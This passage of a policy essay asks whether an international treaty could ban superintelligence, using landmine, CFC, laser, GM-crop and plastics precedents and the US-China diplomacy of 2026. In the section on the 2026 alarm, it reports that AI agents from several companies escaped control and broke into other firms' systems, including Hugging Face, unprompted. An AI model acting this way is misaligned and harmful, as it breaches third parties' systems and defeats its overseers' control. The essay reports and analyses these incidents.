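 this argument has two sympathetic critics. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who are German political scientists, point out that it makes autonomous weapons acceptable as soon as they can tell civilians from fighters. Better software might eventually do that more reliably than a frightened soldier. They would rather base the case on human dignity, since a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object however accurate it is.

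Autonomy is also harder to define than a mine, because it is something many kinds of weapon can do, to different degrees. A drone that a pilot controls in the morning may choose its own targets in the afternoon without looking any different. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but to check a ban on autonomy they would have to know how an army had used its software in a particular attack. A treaty that requires human control might be easier to write than one that bans a category of weapon, but it would be no easier to verify.

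The campaign against autonomous weapons can point to few identifiable victims. Mines cause recognisable injuries, but someone killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as someone killed by a piloted one. For years governments could also say that the weapons did not exist yet, and the phrase "killer robots" made them sound like science fiction. That excuse is weaker now that the weapons are, according to ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, already in use and spreading fast. But as they spread, armed forces have more to lose from a ban.

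Most of these problems are worse for a campaign about superintelligence. Superintelligence has no victims, and governments do not agree on how to define it. The limits on computing power that Scher and colleagues propose avoid only part of the definition problem.

### How a cause gets a campaign

Many serious problems never become the subject of a campaign. Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, found that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which ones do. In disarmament, these gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. International negotiations followed when they took up the trade in small arms, but there were none on depleted uranium, a toxic metal used in armour-piercing shells, which they did not take up.

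Academics had warned about autonomous weapons for years and formed a committee in 2009, but governments paid little attention until Human Rights Watch adopted the issue in 2012. A campaign against the weapons began a few months later, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the subject within about a year. The timing suggests that Human Rights Watch made a difference, though influential organisations like it may also choose issues that are about to succeed anyway. Individual staff matter too, because they move between organisations and bring their favourite issues with them.

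If Carpenter is right, persuading one gatekeeper, such as the Red Cross or Human Rights Watch, could help an AI treaty more than founding several new groups. This may be difficult, because the Red Cross works to protect people in war, and Human Rights Watch documents abuses by interviewing victims and witnesses, and an extinction that has not happened has neither. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* might suit such organisations better, since it avoids the word "extinction" and includes dangers that already have victims.

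### What the three campaigns imply for an AI treaty

| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Thousands every year, with recognisable injuries | Survivors of two bombings and many tests | Few confirmed, with no distinctive injury |
| Military value | Modest, except on a threatened border | Central to the defence of nine countries | High and rising |
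| Checking compliance | Fairly easy, because stockpiles can be counted and explosions reveal new mines | Possible with intrusive inspections | Very hard, because autonomy depends on software |
| Great powers | United States, Russia and China outside | All nuclear-armed states outside | Russia obstructs, the United States avoids binding rules, China is open to a protocol |
| Result by December 2026 | 162 members | 75 members | No treaty |

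Of the three cases, landmines had the most visible victims and the lowest military value, and the campaign against them went furthest. Three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. But the three powers that mattered most have not joined even the Mine Ban Treaty, which long ago passed one-third of states, the point at which norms tend to spread by themselves.

The Mine Ban Treaty did a great deal of good without the powers that stayed outside it, because the harm from mines can be reduced a little at a time. Each minefield that a member clears saves people there, whatever Russia does. Superintelligence is different if its critics are right about the danger. If nine of the ten countries able to build it stopped and the tenth carried on, people in all ten would still face most of the risk. The nine might gain some time, but only if they had been ahead.

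These treaties also relied on stigma and imposed no trade penalties on countries that stayed outside, so they do not test the proposal by ControlAI and Conjecture for a coalition of middle powers to cut off chips and trade. But they give some idea of how firmly such a coalition might hold. Five democracies withdrew from the mine ban when they felt threatened, although staying in would have been a much smaller burden than a trade war with the United States.

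## How much depends on the cost of giving the technology up

Five countries left the mine ban once they decided that they might need mines. Perhaps governments ban only what they can easily do without, and campaigners get the credit. PauseAI is more optimistic, and argues in its *Theory of Change* that a treaty can ban superhuman AI because treaties have already banned lasers built to blind people and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

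### Spray cans and skin cancer

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would break down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reaction does not use it up. In 1971 researchers had estimated that losing 1 per cent of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

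American shoppers reacted before the federal government did. They soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, said it would stop using CFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned them in most spray cans in 1978. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks the public responded so strongly because people could easily picture skin cancer and had little need for spray cans.

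Some other countries that produced CFCs soon acted too, though generally less strictly. Most Europeans paid little attention to the ozone layer, and their governments listened to the manufacturers. Britain, which earned a good deal from exporting CFCs, was especially reluctant to act. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs.

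Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. Scientists had expected a slow decline, and they disagreed about whether CFCs or natural causes were to blame. But the idea of a "hole" in the sky alarmed people in a way that a gradual trend had not. In September 1987, before scientists had agreed on the cause, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

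### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. In the 1970s one of its executives told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". In September 1986 the company announced that it supported an international protocol to limit emissions, though it still saw no immediate danger at current levels and expected the science to remain uncertain for many years. It said that substitutes could be on sale in large quantities within about five years if companies had a reason to produce them.

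*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the change mainly to profits. The fall in aerosol sales had left American manufacturers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and DuPont expected to be better than most rivals at making them. But few customers would pay that price while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

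Those customers could afford the change. Suppose that a $500 refrigerator contained $5 worth of CFCs. Even if the substitute cost ten times as much, the price would rise by only

$50 − $5 = $45,

or 9 per cent.

DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition away from CFCs, while the EPA wanted ten. In March 1988, however, DuPont decided to stop making CFCs altogether. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, an environmental lawyer who had pressed for deeper cuts welcomed the decision but considered it late.

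DuPont's history makes it hard to separate the effect of advocacy from the effect of cost. Its scientists had identified possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but the company stopped funding the research when pressure for regulation eased in the early 1980s. CFCs were cheap to give up in 1987 partly because campaigners and shoppers had made them less profitable ten years earlier.

### Rival explanations for the Montreal Protocol

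Sunstein argues that the American government pushed for the treaty because it expected to gain far more than it would lose. The EPA's estimates at the time support him.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
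| Costs to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars | – | 21 | 21 |

On these figures, the treaty's benefits would have been about 170 times its cost, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have been 65 times the cost. But other countries' emissions were growing, so an American ban alone would have saved almost none of the ozone layer by 2100.

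Sunstein draws on two historians of the negotiations who emphasise different things. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, considered a study by the president's economic advisers a major breakthrough. It found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, which helped settle an argument inside the Reagan administration. Edward Parson credits the size of the cuts mainly to a group of American officials who held an extreme position for months against opposition at home and abroad.

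Reiner Grundmann, who studies science and technology, thinks the economic study did not decide anything. His *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012) responds to a newspaper article in which Sunstein praised Reagan's use of cost-benefit analysis. Grundmann argues that a coalition of scientists and officials won despite long resistance from the White House. He adds that American manufacturers wanted their European competitors to face the same limits, and that Europe gave way after the German Greens entered parliament. But the Greens won their first seats in 1983, and European governments were still urging caution when the final negotiations began.

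Low costs explain why an agreement was possible better than they explain its timing. Talks had stalled in 1984, although the United States already stood to gain from a treaty. Over the next three years, scientists discovered the ozone hole, an international assessment predicted large losses of ozone if CFC use kept growing, and DuPont went from opposing limits to supporting them. Public concern mattered most at the beginning, when it produced the aerosol ban, and again when the discovery of the hole revived that concern. In 1987, the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask the president to seek deep cuts.

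### How trade restrictions made joining worthwhile

A country could have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, gone on using cheap CFCs and still benefited from the ozone layer that others were paying to protect. It might also have attracted the factories that members closed. To prevent this, the treaty bans trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in products that contain them. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) considers the trade ban the main reason countries joined and complied.

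The ban hurts an outsider more as membership grows. Suppose that replacing CFCs would cost a country $10 million a year, and that it loses $100,000 a year in trade with each member. Joining becomes the cheaper choice once the treaty has more than

$10,000,000 ÷ $100,000 = 100

members. If richer members pay $6 million of the cost, joining becomes cheaper after only

$4,000,000 ÷ $100,000 = 40.

Every country that joins then makes staying out more expensive for the rest. The real treaty combined the same two incentives. Poorer countries had ten extra years before they had to make cuts, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs. India had planned to expand CFC production but joined in 1992 as its export market shrank and members promised it money, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

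Outsiders also had to believe that members would carry out the threat of a trade ban. The economist Scott Barrett thinks they did, because the ban protected members from losing business to countries that stayed out. He wrote in 2008 that members had never needed to impose it.

The coalition of middle powers that ControlAI and Conjecture propose would have a harder time. Refusing to buy foreign refrigerators costs a country little, but the Netherlands would lose some of its most valuable exports if it refused to sell chip-making machines. Barrett (1999) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest when countries have most to gain from it. Deterring free-riders then takes severe penalties, which tend to hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may not believe the threat.

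Members would also struggle to recognise the products they had agreed to keep out. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but a program written with the help of a forbidden AI system may look like any other. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had a similar problem with goods that were made using CFCs but contained none. They meant to restrict these goods, but dropped the idea when experts judged it impractical.

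### What armies gave up with blinding lasers

Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross began pressing for a ban on blinding lasers in the 1980s. The Red Cross brought together lawyers, soldiers and eye specialists, who explained that a portable laser could permanently blind people at long range and that doctors could do little for them. In 1995 Human Rights Watch publicised American research on such weapons, but no mass movement took part in the campaign.

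The United States at first resisted a ban on blinding lasers, then changed its policy in September 1995. A Chinese company had begun offering a portable laser for sale, and American officers could expect such weapons to injure their own troops if they spread. In October the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons by consensus. The same conference could not agree to ban landmines, which many armies already owned and used.

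The protocol forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not forbid lasers that guide bombs, measure distances or disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if they sometimes blind a soldier by accident. Armies therefore kept the lasers they valued most and gave up a weapon that few of them had and that they could replace with a rifle. Russia, China, Britain, France and the United States have all joined, with the United States ratifying in 2009.

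Campaigners can fairly cite the protocol as a ban that came before a weapon was in wide use and that the great powers joined. The Red Cross and Sweden probably made the ban happen sooner, and without them governments might not have bothered. But the protocol is weak evidence of whether states would give up something they expected to make them much stronger.

### Genetically modified crops and the right to refuse

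The first large shipments of American genetically modified soya reached Europe in 1996, when the scandal over mad cow disease had already made many people distrust official assurances about food. Protesters met the ships, supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, and in 1998 the European Union stopped approving new modified crops for almost six years.

European governments also wanted international rules. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, collapsed in February 1999 because the United States and five other exporters of farm products objected to the draft. Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in January 2000, and it took effect in 2003. It now has more than 170 members. The United States is not a member because it never ratified the biodiversity convention to which the protocol belongs.

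Under the Cartagena Protocol, an exporter must get the importing country's consent before first sending it living modified organisms, such as seeds, for release into the environment. The importing country may refuse even if the science is uncertain. Grain for food, animal feed or processing faces a much lighter procedure, which relies on sharing information and labeling shipments that may contain modified organisms. The protocol does not limit research or stop any country from growing modified crops at home. According to industry figures, farmers planted about 44 million hectares of them in 2000 and 190 million in 2019.

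Even in Europe, opposition to genetically modified crops was most effective where alternatives were cheap. Shoppers could buy ordinary tomatoes and bread at much the same price, but livestock farmers depended on imported soya and kept feeding their animals large quantities of modified beans from the Americas.

The Cartagena Protocol shows that public opposition can lead to a binding agreement even if the leading producer doesn't join. The protocol works because an importing country can protect its own fields whatever American farmers plant. A similar AI treaty could let governments refuse foreign AI services, but it would not protect them from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

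### Popular support without a plastics treaty

In March 2022, 175 countries agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. In a 2024 Ipsos poll for the conservation group WWF, about 85 per cent of people across 32 countries supported a ban on single-use plastics. But the session in Busan, South Korea, that was meant to finish the treaty ended on 1 December 2024 without agreement, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25 November* (2024). A second attempt in Geneva in August 2025 also failed.

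The main dispute over the plastics treaty is whether to limit production. About 100 countries want the treaty to address it, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, according to WSOC-TV's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries remain divided*. Most plastic is made from oil and gas, so a cap would reduce what these countries can sell. DuPont could expect to earn more from the substitutes for CFCs, but Saudi Arabia has no comparable replacement for oil. Plastic also has thousands of uses, and no small group of chemicals could replace it in all of them.

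The rules of the talks also help the objectors. At a session in Paris, Saudi Arabia, backed by Iran, India, Brazil and China, challenged a standard rule that lets two-thirds of countries decide when consensus fails. According to Dialogue Earth's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*, negotiators spent two of their five days on the dispute and left the rule unsettled, so every country still has a veto.

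Voting might not have been enough for a cap. If all 184 countries in the talks voted, two-thirds would be

184 × 2/3 ≈ 123,

about 23 more than the group that wants the treaty to address production. The possibility of a vote could still have made the objectors readier to compromise, since none of them would want to lose one.

Heads of delegation to the plastics treaty talks met informally in Bangkok in September 2026 and excluded campaigners and journalists, according to News' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026). In December the chair, Julio Cordano, offered them a guide that includes optional wording that would leave production limits out of the treaty. Environmental groups accused him of favouring the industry. Cordano replied that everyone had to be able to accept the result, and that the treaty could still deal with production as a source of pollution.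 Formal talks are due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027. They may well produce a binding treaty, but it is likely to be about waste unless the oil producers change their position.

### When superintelligence would be cheap to give up

Across these four cases, public support is a poor guide to what governments agreed. There was no mass campaign against blinding lasers, while there has been a large one against plastics. The losses the main powers expected are a better guide, although so few cases cannot prove a rule.

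For superintelligence, that expected loss depends heavily on whether a government thinks it could keep control. Suppose that it values a superintelligence under its control at 100 and losing control at −900. If p is the chance of losing control, building it is worth

100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p = 100 − 1,000p.

At a 1 per cent chance, the government gives up 90 by holding back. At 10 per cent it gives up nothing, and at 50 per cent it avoids an expected loss of 400. Whether it loses or gains by holding back the same technology therefore depends on the probability. These values are invented, and the calculation leaves out the rival in Roussel and colleagues' model of the race. Other values would move the break-even point without removing it.

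Campaigners for a ban can therefore argue that superintelligence resembles CFCs more than plastics, because nobody gives up a benefit by declining to build something that would escape and kill them. A government that believed this would, much like the United States in 1987, have good reason to stop its own companies and an even better reason to want other countries to stop theirs. As the EPA's figures for 2100 suggest, acting alone would mostly delay the harm. On this view, campaigners can reduce what governments think they would lose from a ban by convincing them of the danger.

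Sceptics can reply that governments do not hold this belief, and that the benefits of AI are much easier to see. A treaty would also restrict more than superintelligence. The limit in Scher and colleagues' draft is below the computing power developers already use to train ordinary models, so countries would give up improvements in products people use every day. Specialised AI might make up for some of these losses, particularly in science and medicine, but it may not satisfy an army that expected general systems to give it a decisive advantage.

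A treaty of this kind also lacks a corporate supporter like DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies that would gain from regulation, because regulation seldom hurts every company in an industry. Makers of specialised AI or of equipment for monitoring chips might gain. So might a company that already had the best models, if a treaty let it keep selling them and barred competitors from training better ones. But that company would want a freeze that preserved its lead, and critics already suspect the large developers of seeking rules that protect them.

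The ozone negotiations are somewhat encouraging because governments acted while scientists were still arguing over what caused the hole. But the expected American cost was $21 billion, spread over many decades. A government asked to give up what it sees as the most valuable technology in the world would probably demand stronger evidence. Scientists could also measure ozone every year, whereas there is no agreed way to measure how close a future AI system would come to escaping control.

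A government's treatment of its own companies is better evidence of its beliefs than its statements about the danger. The United States banned most CFC aerosols nine years before the Montreal Protocol, without waiting for Europe. By December 2026, no government had prohibited its own developers from building superintelligence. This could be because governments took the danger seriously but feared a rival, or because they believed their own developers would stay in control of it.

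## What the AI alarm of 2026 produced between governments

Many campaigners expect a crisis to produce the binding agreements that argument alone has not. The summer of 2026 was the first serious test of that expectation, because AI agents broke into outside computer systems shortly before the American and Chinese leaders were due to meet twice. By early December the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They had not agreed to limit AI development, and there was no sign that they were negotiating limits.

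### Why a crisis is seldom enough

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal a greater danger, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition only partly. It was sudden and revealed a greater danger, but most people in Engagious' August tests had not heard of it, so many officials were worried before most voters were.

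The American political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why alarm often fails to change policy. Officials have to recognise a problem, a workable proposal has to be ready, and the people in power have to want to act. Kingdon called the short period when all three coincide a policy window. Advocates usually develop their proposals years earlier and attach them to whatever problem opens the window. A proposal is unlikely to last that long unless specialists think it feasible and its cost seems tolerable.

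Kingdon studied American domestic policy. A treaty needs a window in two capitals at once. If each were open a fifth of the time and the two were unrelated, both would be open only

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4 per cent of the time. A crisis that frightens both governments could open both windows together.

Proposals for a ban existed before July 2026. Scher and colleagues had published their draft treaty in November 2025. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords urged the British government to champion an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). But specialists still doubted that inspectors could verify a ban. A communication channel was much easier to adopt. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

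### From the July break-in to the Washington summit

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. By 3 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Within days, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for slower progress. On 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's top place on the leaders' agenda to concerns about catastrophic risks to humanity.

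The UN General Assembly opened the following week. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and writes as a campaigner, reports in *Statement* (2026) that on 21 September the UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned, after the Hugging Face break-in, that safeguards were "unravelling". That day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. On the 22nd António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On the 23rd Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

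Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week. Late on 25 September the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", along with a channel for incidents. The White House used the term to mean AI in general, and The Express Tribune reported that China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

At talks before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, the American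 government might report it, or might decide the matter was commercial and say nothing, and either would be consistent with what the White House published.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation.

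### Shenzhen and the weeks after it

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, led the preparations for the next summit. In a speech on 10 November he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper, he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and give each government a direct way to warn the other of serious incidents. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

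Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a two-day summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Trump spoke more broadly of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate regulation. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean in practice, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

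A few days later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Guterres asked states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI's risks. He wants it in place next year, with independent oversight, but he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take it up. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security.

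### What the results require

The announcements sound weightier than the commitments behind them.

| Result | Form | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary pledge by six companies | Internal controls and outside auditing, with no legal penalty for stopping |
| The Finnish and Norwegian declaration and the Paris Call | Political statements by 22 countries and 18 leaders | Nothing in law |
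| Dialogue and incident channel, 25 September | Communication channel, described in a White House fact sheet | Meetings and a line of contact |
| Human control of military decisions, 19 November | Spoken understanding, reported by Bessent | Unclear, because there is no published text |
| Limits on developing AI | Binding obligation | None by early December |

The understanding on military decisions was not in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. The leaders could have published it, as they did with other agreements. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Putin put their shared position on nuclear war into a joint declaration that same day. In 2024 the White House also included the narrower understanding on nuclear weapons and AI in its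 written account of the meeting. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of military action, but a later government could more easily deny or reinterpret it because it was not published.

The two governments already describe the conversation differently. Bessent summarized it by saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency reported that Xi had urged the two countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent's wording covers only major military operations, while Xi's could also cover a civilian system that escapes from a laboratory.

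Even Bessent's version leaves a lot open, since an officer who takes a minute to approve a list of 500 targets chosen by AI is "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, supports the understanding but warned that commanders without clearly defined limits might come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure. Both countries want AI in their armed forces. Liao said China's military was trying to use it to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and in September Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

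Two bills introduced in the US Senate in June could write part of the understanding into American law. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), they aim to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had not passed either bill by late November, and they would not bind China.

None of these results would stop a company from training a more capable model, and a government could keep every promise in the table while still building superintelligence as fast as it can.

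### Why neither government will slow down

American officials give several reasons for refusing to slow AI, and a treaty would address some better than others. Trump's main reason is the race with China. He told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead. A verified agreement that stopped both countries might address this concern, but only if he came to care more about preventing a Chinese victory than about pursuing an American one.

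Bessent also said that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. News of AI-assisted attacks can therefore strengthen the case for faster development. A treaty limiting new training would not remove the models attackers already have, so he could ask for an exception for defensive work.

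Trump also worries about the economic cost of AI rules. After Shenzhen he said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The limits in the MIRI draft would almost certainly fail that test, whatever China did.

His administration also objects to international control itself. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed the new dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This objection applies most strongly to a UN body. The president might more readily accept a treaty between two governments that inspect each other, as in the arms agreements with the Soviet Union.

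China's public case puts more weight on development. In August 2025 its government published a plan to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. A month earlier Li Qiang, the premier, had warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A government that argues this will probably see a halt as a way to keep it in second place, particularly if American chip restrictions continue. Chinese state media's rejection of Amodei's slowdown fits that reading, but the reading is an inference about the leaders' motives, which they have little reason to reveal before a negotiation.

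### How public concern reaches decisions in China

Public concern can influence Chinese officials even without elections. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested this in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016) by sending requests for help to 2,103 county governments through their websites. About a third replied. Counties were considerably more likely to reply when the sender threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials.

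Public anger can change national policy as well. Heavy smog over Beijing in January 2013 caused widespread anger, and that September the government set targets for cutting air pollution. But people could see the smog, and the leaders breathed it too.

Neither route leads easily to a treaty on superintelligence. The decision would belong to the top leadership, and there is no higher official to complain to. Organising a national campaign would be dangerous. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often tolerated harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action. A Chinese version of PauseAI would be a clear target, even if its demands were close to what Xi says about human control.

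China may also have less public concern to organise. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's AI Index, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But the Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. The survey came before the incidents of 2026 and did not ask about extinction, so Chinese opinion on that danger could be quite different.

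Chinese scientists and security officials are therefore a more plausible source of pressure for restraint. Some leading Chinese researchers have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, so they can express such views in public. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the leadership listens to them on this subject.

### Legislators who want a ban

Sanders and Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September and cited the summer's incidents as a reason for it. The bill's unusually broad definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That could cover AI well short of what most researchers call superintelligence. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

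The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would make it American policy to pursue international agreements preventing superintelligence worldwide. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would work on them with the State Department, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Of the proposals in Congress, it comes closest to requesting treaty talks. But the president conducts negotiations, and a president who opposed the goal could hold meetings without seeking an agreement. The bill's methods also include export controls, which might make China less willing to sign.

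Few people expect the bill to pass soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a later speech and plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

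Other Democrats have asked for parts of the same programme. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". In November, Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about how hard it is to control systems far more capable than people.

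In Britain, one stated purpose of the bill Alex Sobel introduced is to secure "demonstrable progress towards an international agreement" on prohibition (ControlAI, *UK ASI Security Bill*). Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government refused to support the bill but was considering narrower national security measures.

### What explains the timing

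The dialogue and the channel followed the break-in at Hugging Face by about ten weeks. Public alarm, security fears, appeals from the companies and the diplomatic calendar could each have contributed. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and China had chosen Shenzhen a year earlier for the November summit. Governments like to have something to announce at such meetings, so the calendar may explain the dates of the agreements better than it explains their subject.

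These diplomatic efforts match security fears more closely than other public concerns. American officials proposed an alert system for threats to national security, and the understanding in Shenzhen was about military decisions. Neither deals with jobs, children or data centres, the worries that American voters mention most readily. Governments had reason to be afraid after one company's AI agents attacked another company without anyone ordering it. If the target had been in China, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for an American operation, a kind of misunderstanding that a channel between the two governments could prevent.

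Company appeals are a weaker explanation. Bessent was already working on the channel at talks on 19 and 20 September, before the executives briefed the Security Council. Their earlier appeals may have influenced him, and his later interest in shared testing methods resembles what they requested. But several executives had also asked for slower development, which neither government agreed to.

The effect of public alarm is the hardest to assess. Trump rejected international control in late September, after Coxon's warning had spread widely. In November, after elections in which many voters said AI and data centres had influenced them, he spoke of moderate regulation and joint guardrails. Electoral pressure could explain the change, but he had also just met Xi, and he repeated that whoever won the race would win. The link is clearer for legislators, since Sanders and Casar said they were responding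 to the incidents.

In Kingdon's terms, both governments came to recognise a problem over the summer. They had a channel ready that required almost nothing of them. Proposals for a ban were also available, but neither leader wanted one.

### What each theory of change would have predicted

Five months is too short to expect a treaty. Suppose someone gave equal odds to two views. On one, an alarm like this has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a treaty within three years, at a steady monthly rate. On the other, it never does. The first view gives a chance of

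0.5^(5/36) ≈ 0.91

that no treaty would appear in the first five months. Seeing none should therefore reduce confidence in that view only from 50 per cent to

0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 1) ≈ 0.48,

or 48 per cent. Intermediate outcomes, such as an instruction to diplomats to negotiate, are better evidence this early.

The theory that officials act before voters best describes what happened between Washington and Beijing. Treasury and other officials arranged the channel in talks with little public involvement. But the theory's supporters also expect insiders to choose restraint once they understand the danger, and Bessent insists that competition will continue.

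Supporters of a treaty led by willing states can cite the declaration that Finland and Norway led, but its 22 countries are only about 11 per cent of the UN's membership, far below the one-third at which norms tend to spread on their own. Macron went further at the Bridgetown summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access. His proposal would use trade to enforce a standard, as ControlAI and Conjecture recommend, but it is much milder than an embargo.

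The movement did not turn the alarm into a pause. PauseAI and sceptics of public campaigns would both have predicted that a movement this small could not do so. The sceptics can also cite the White House accord, which let companies take credit for accepting oversight without any legal obligation. Campaigners who start from everyday harms have achieved the least in diplomacy, but their approach was supposed to work through domestic politics first, so it may need more time.

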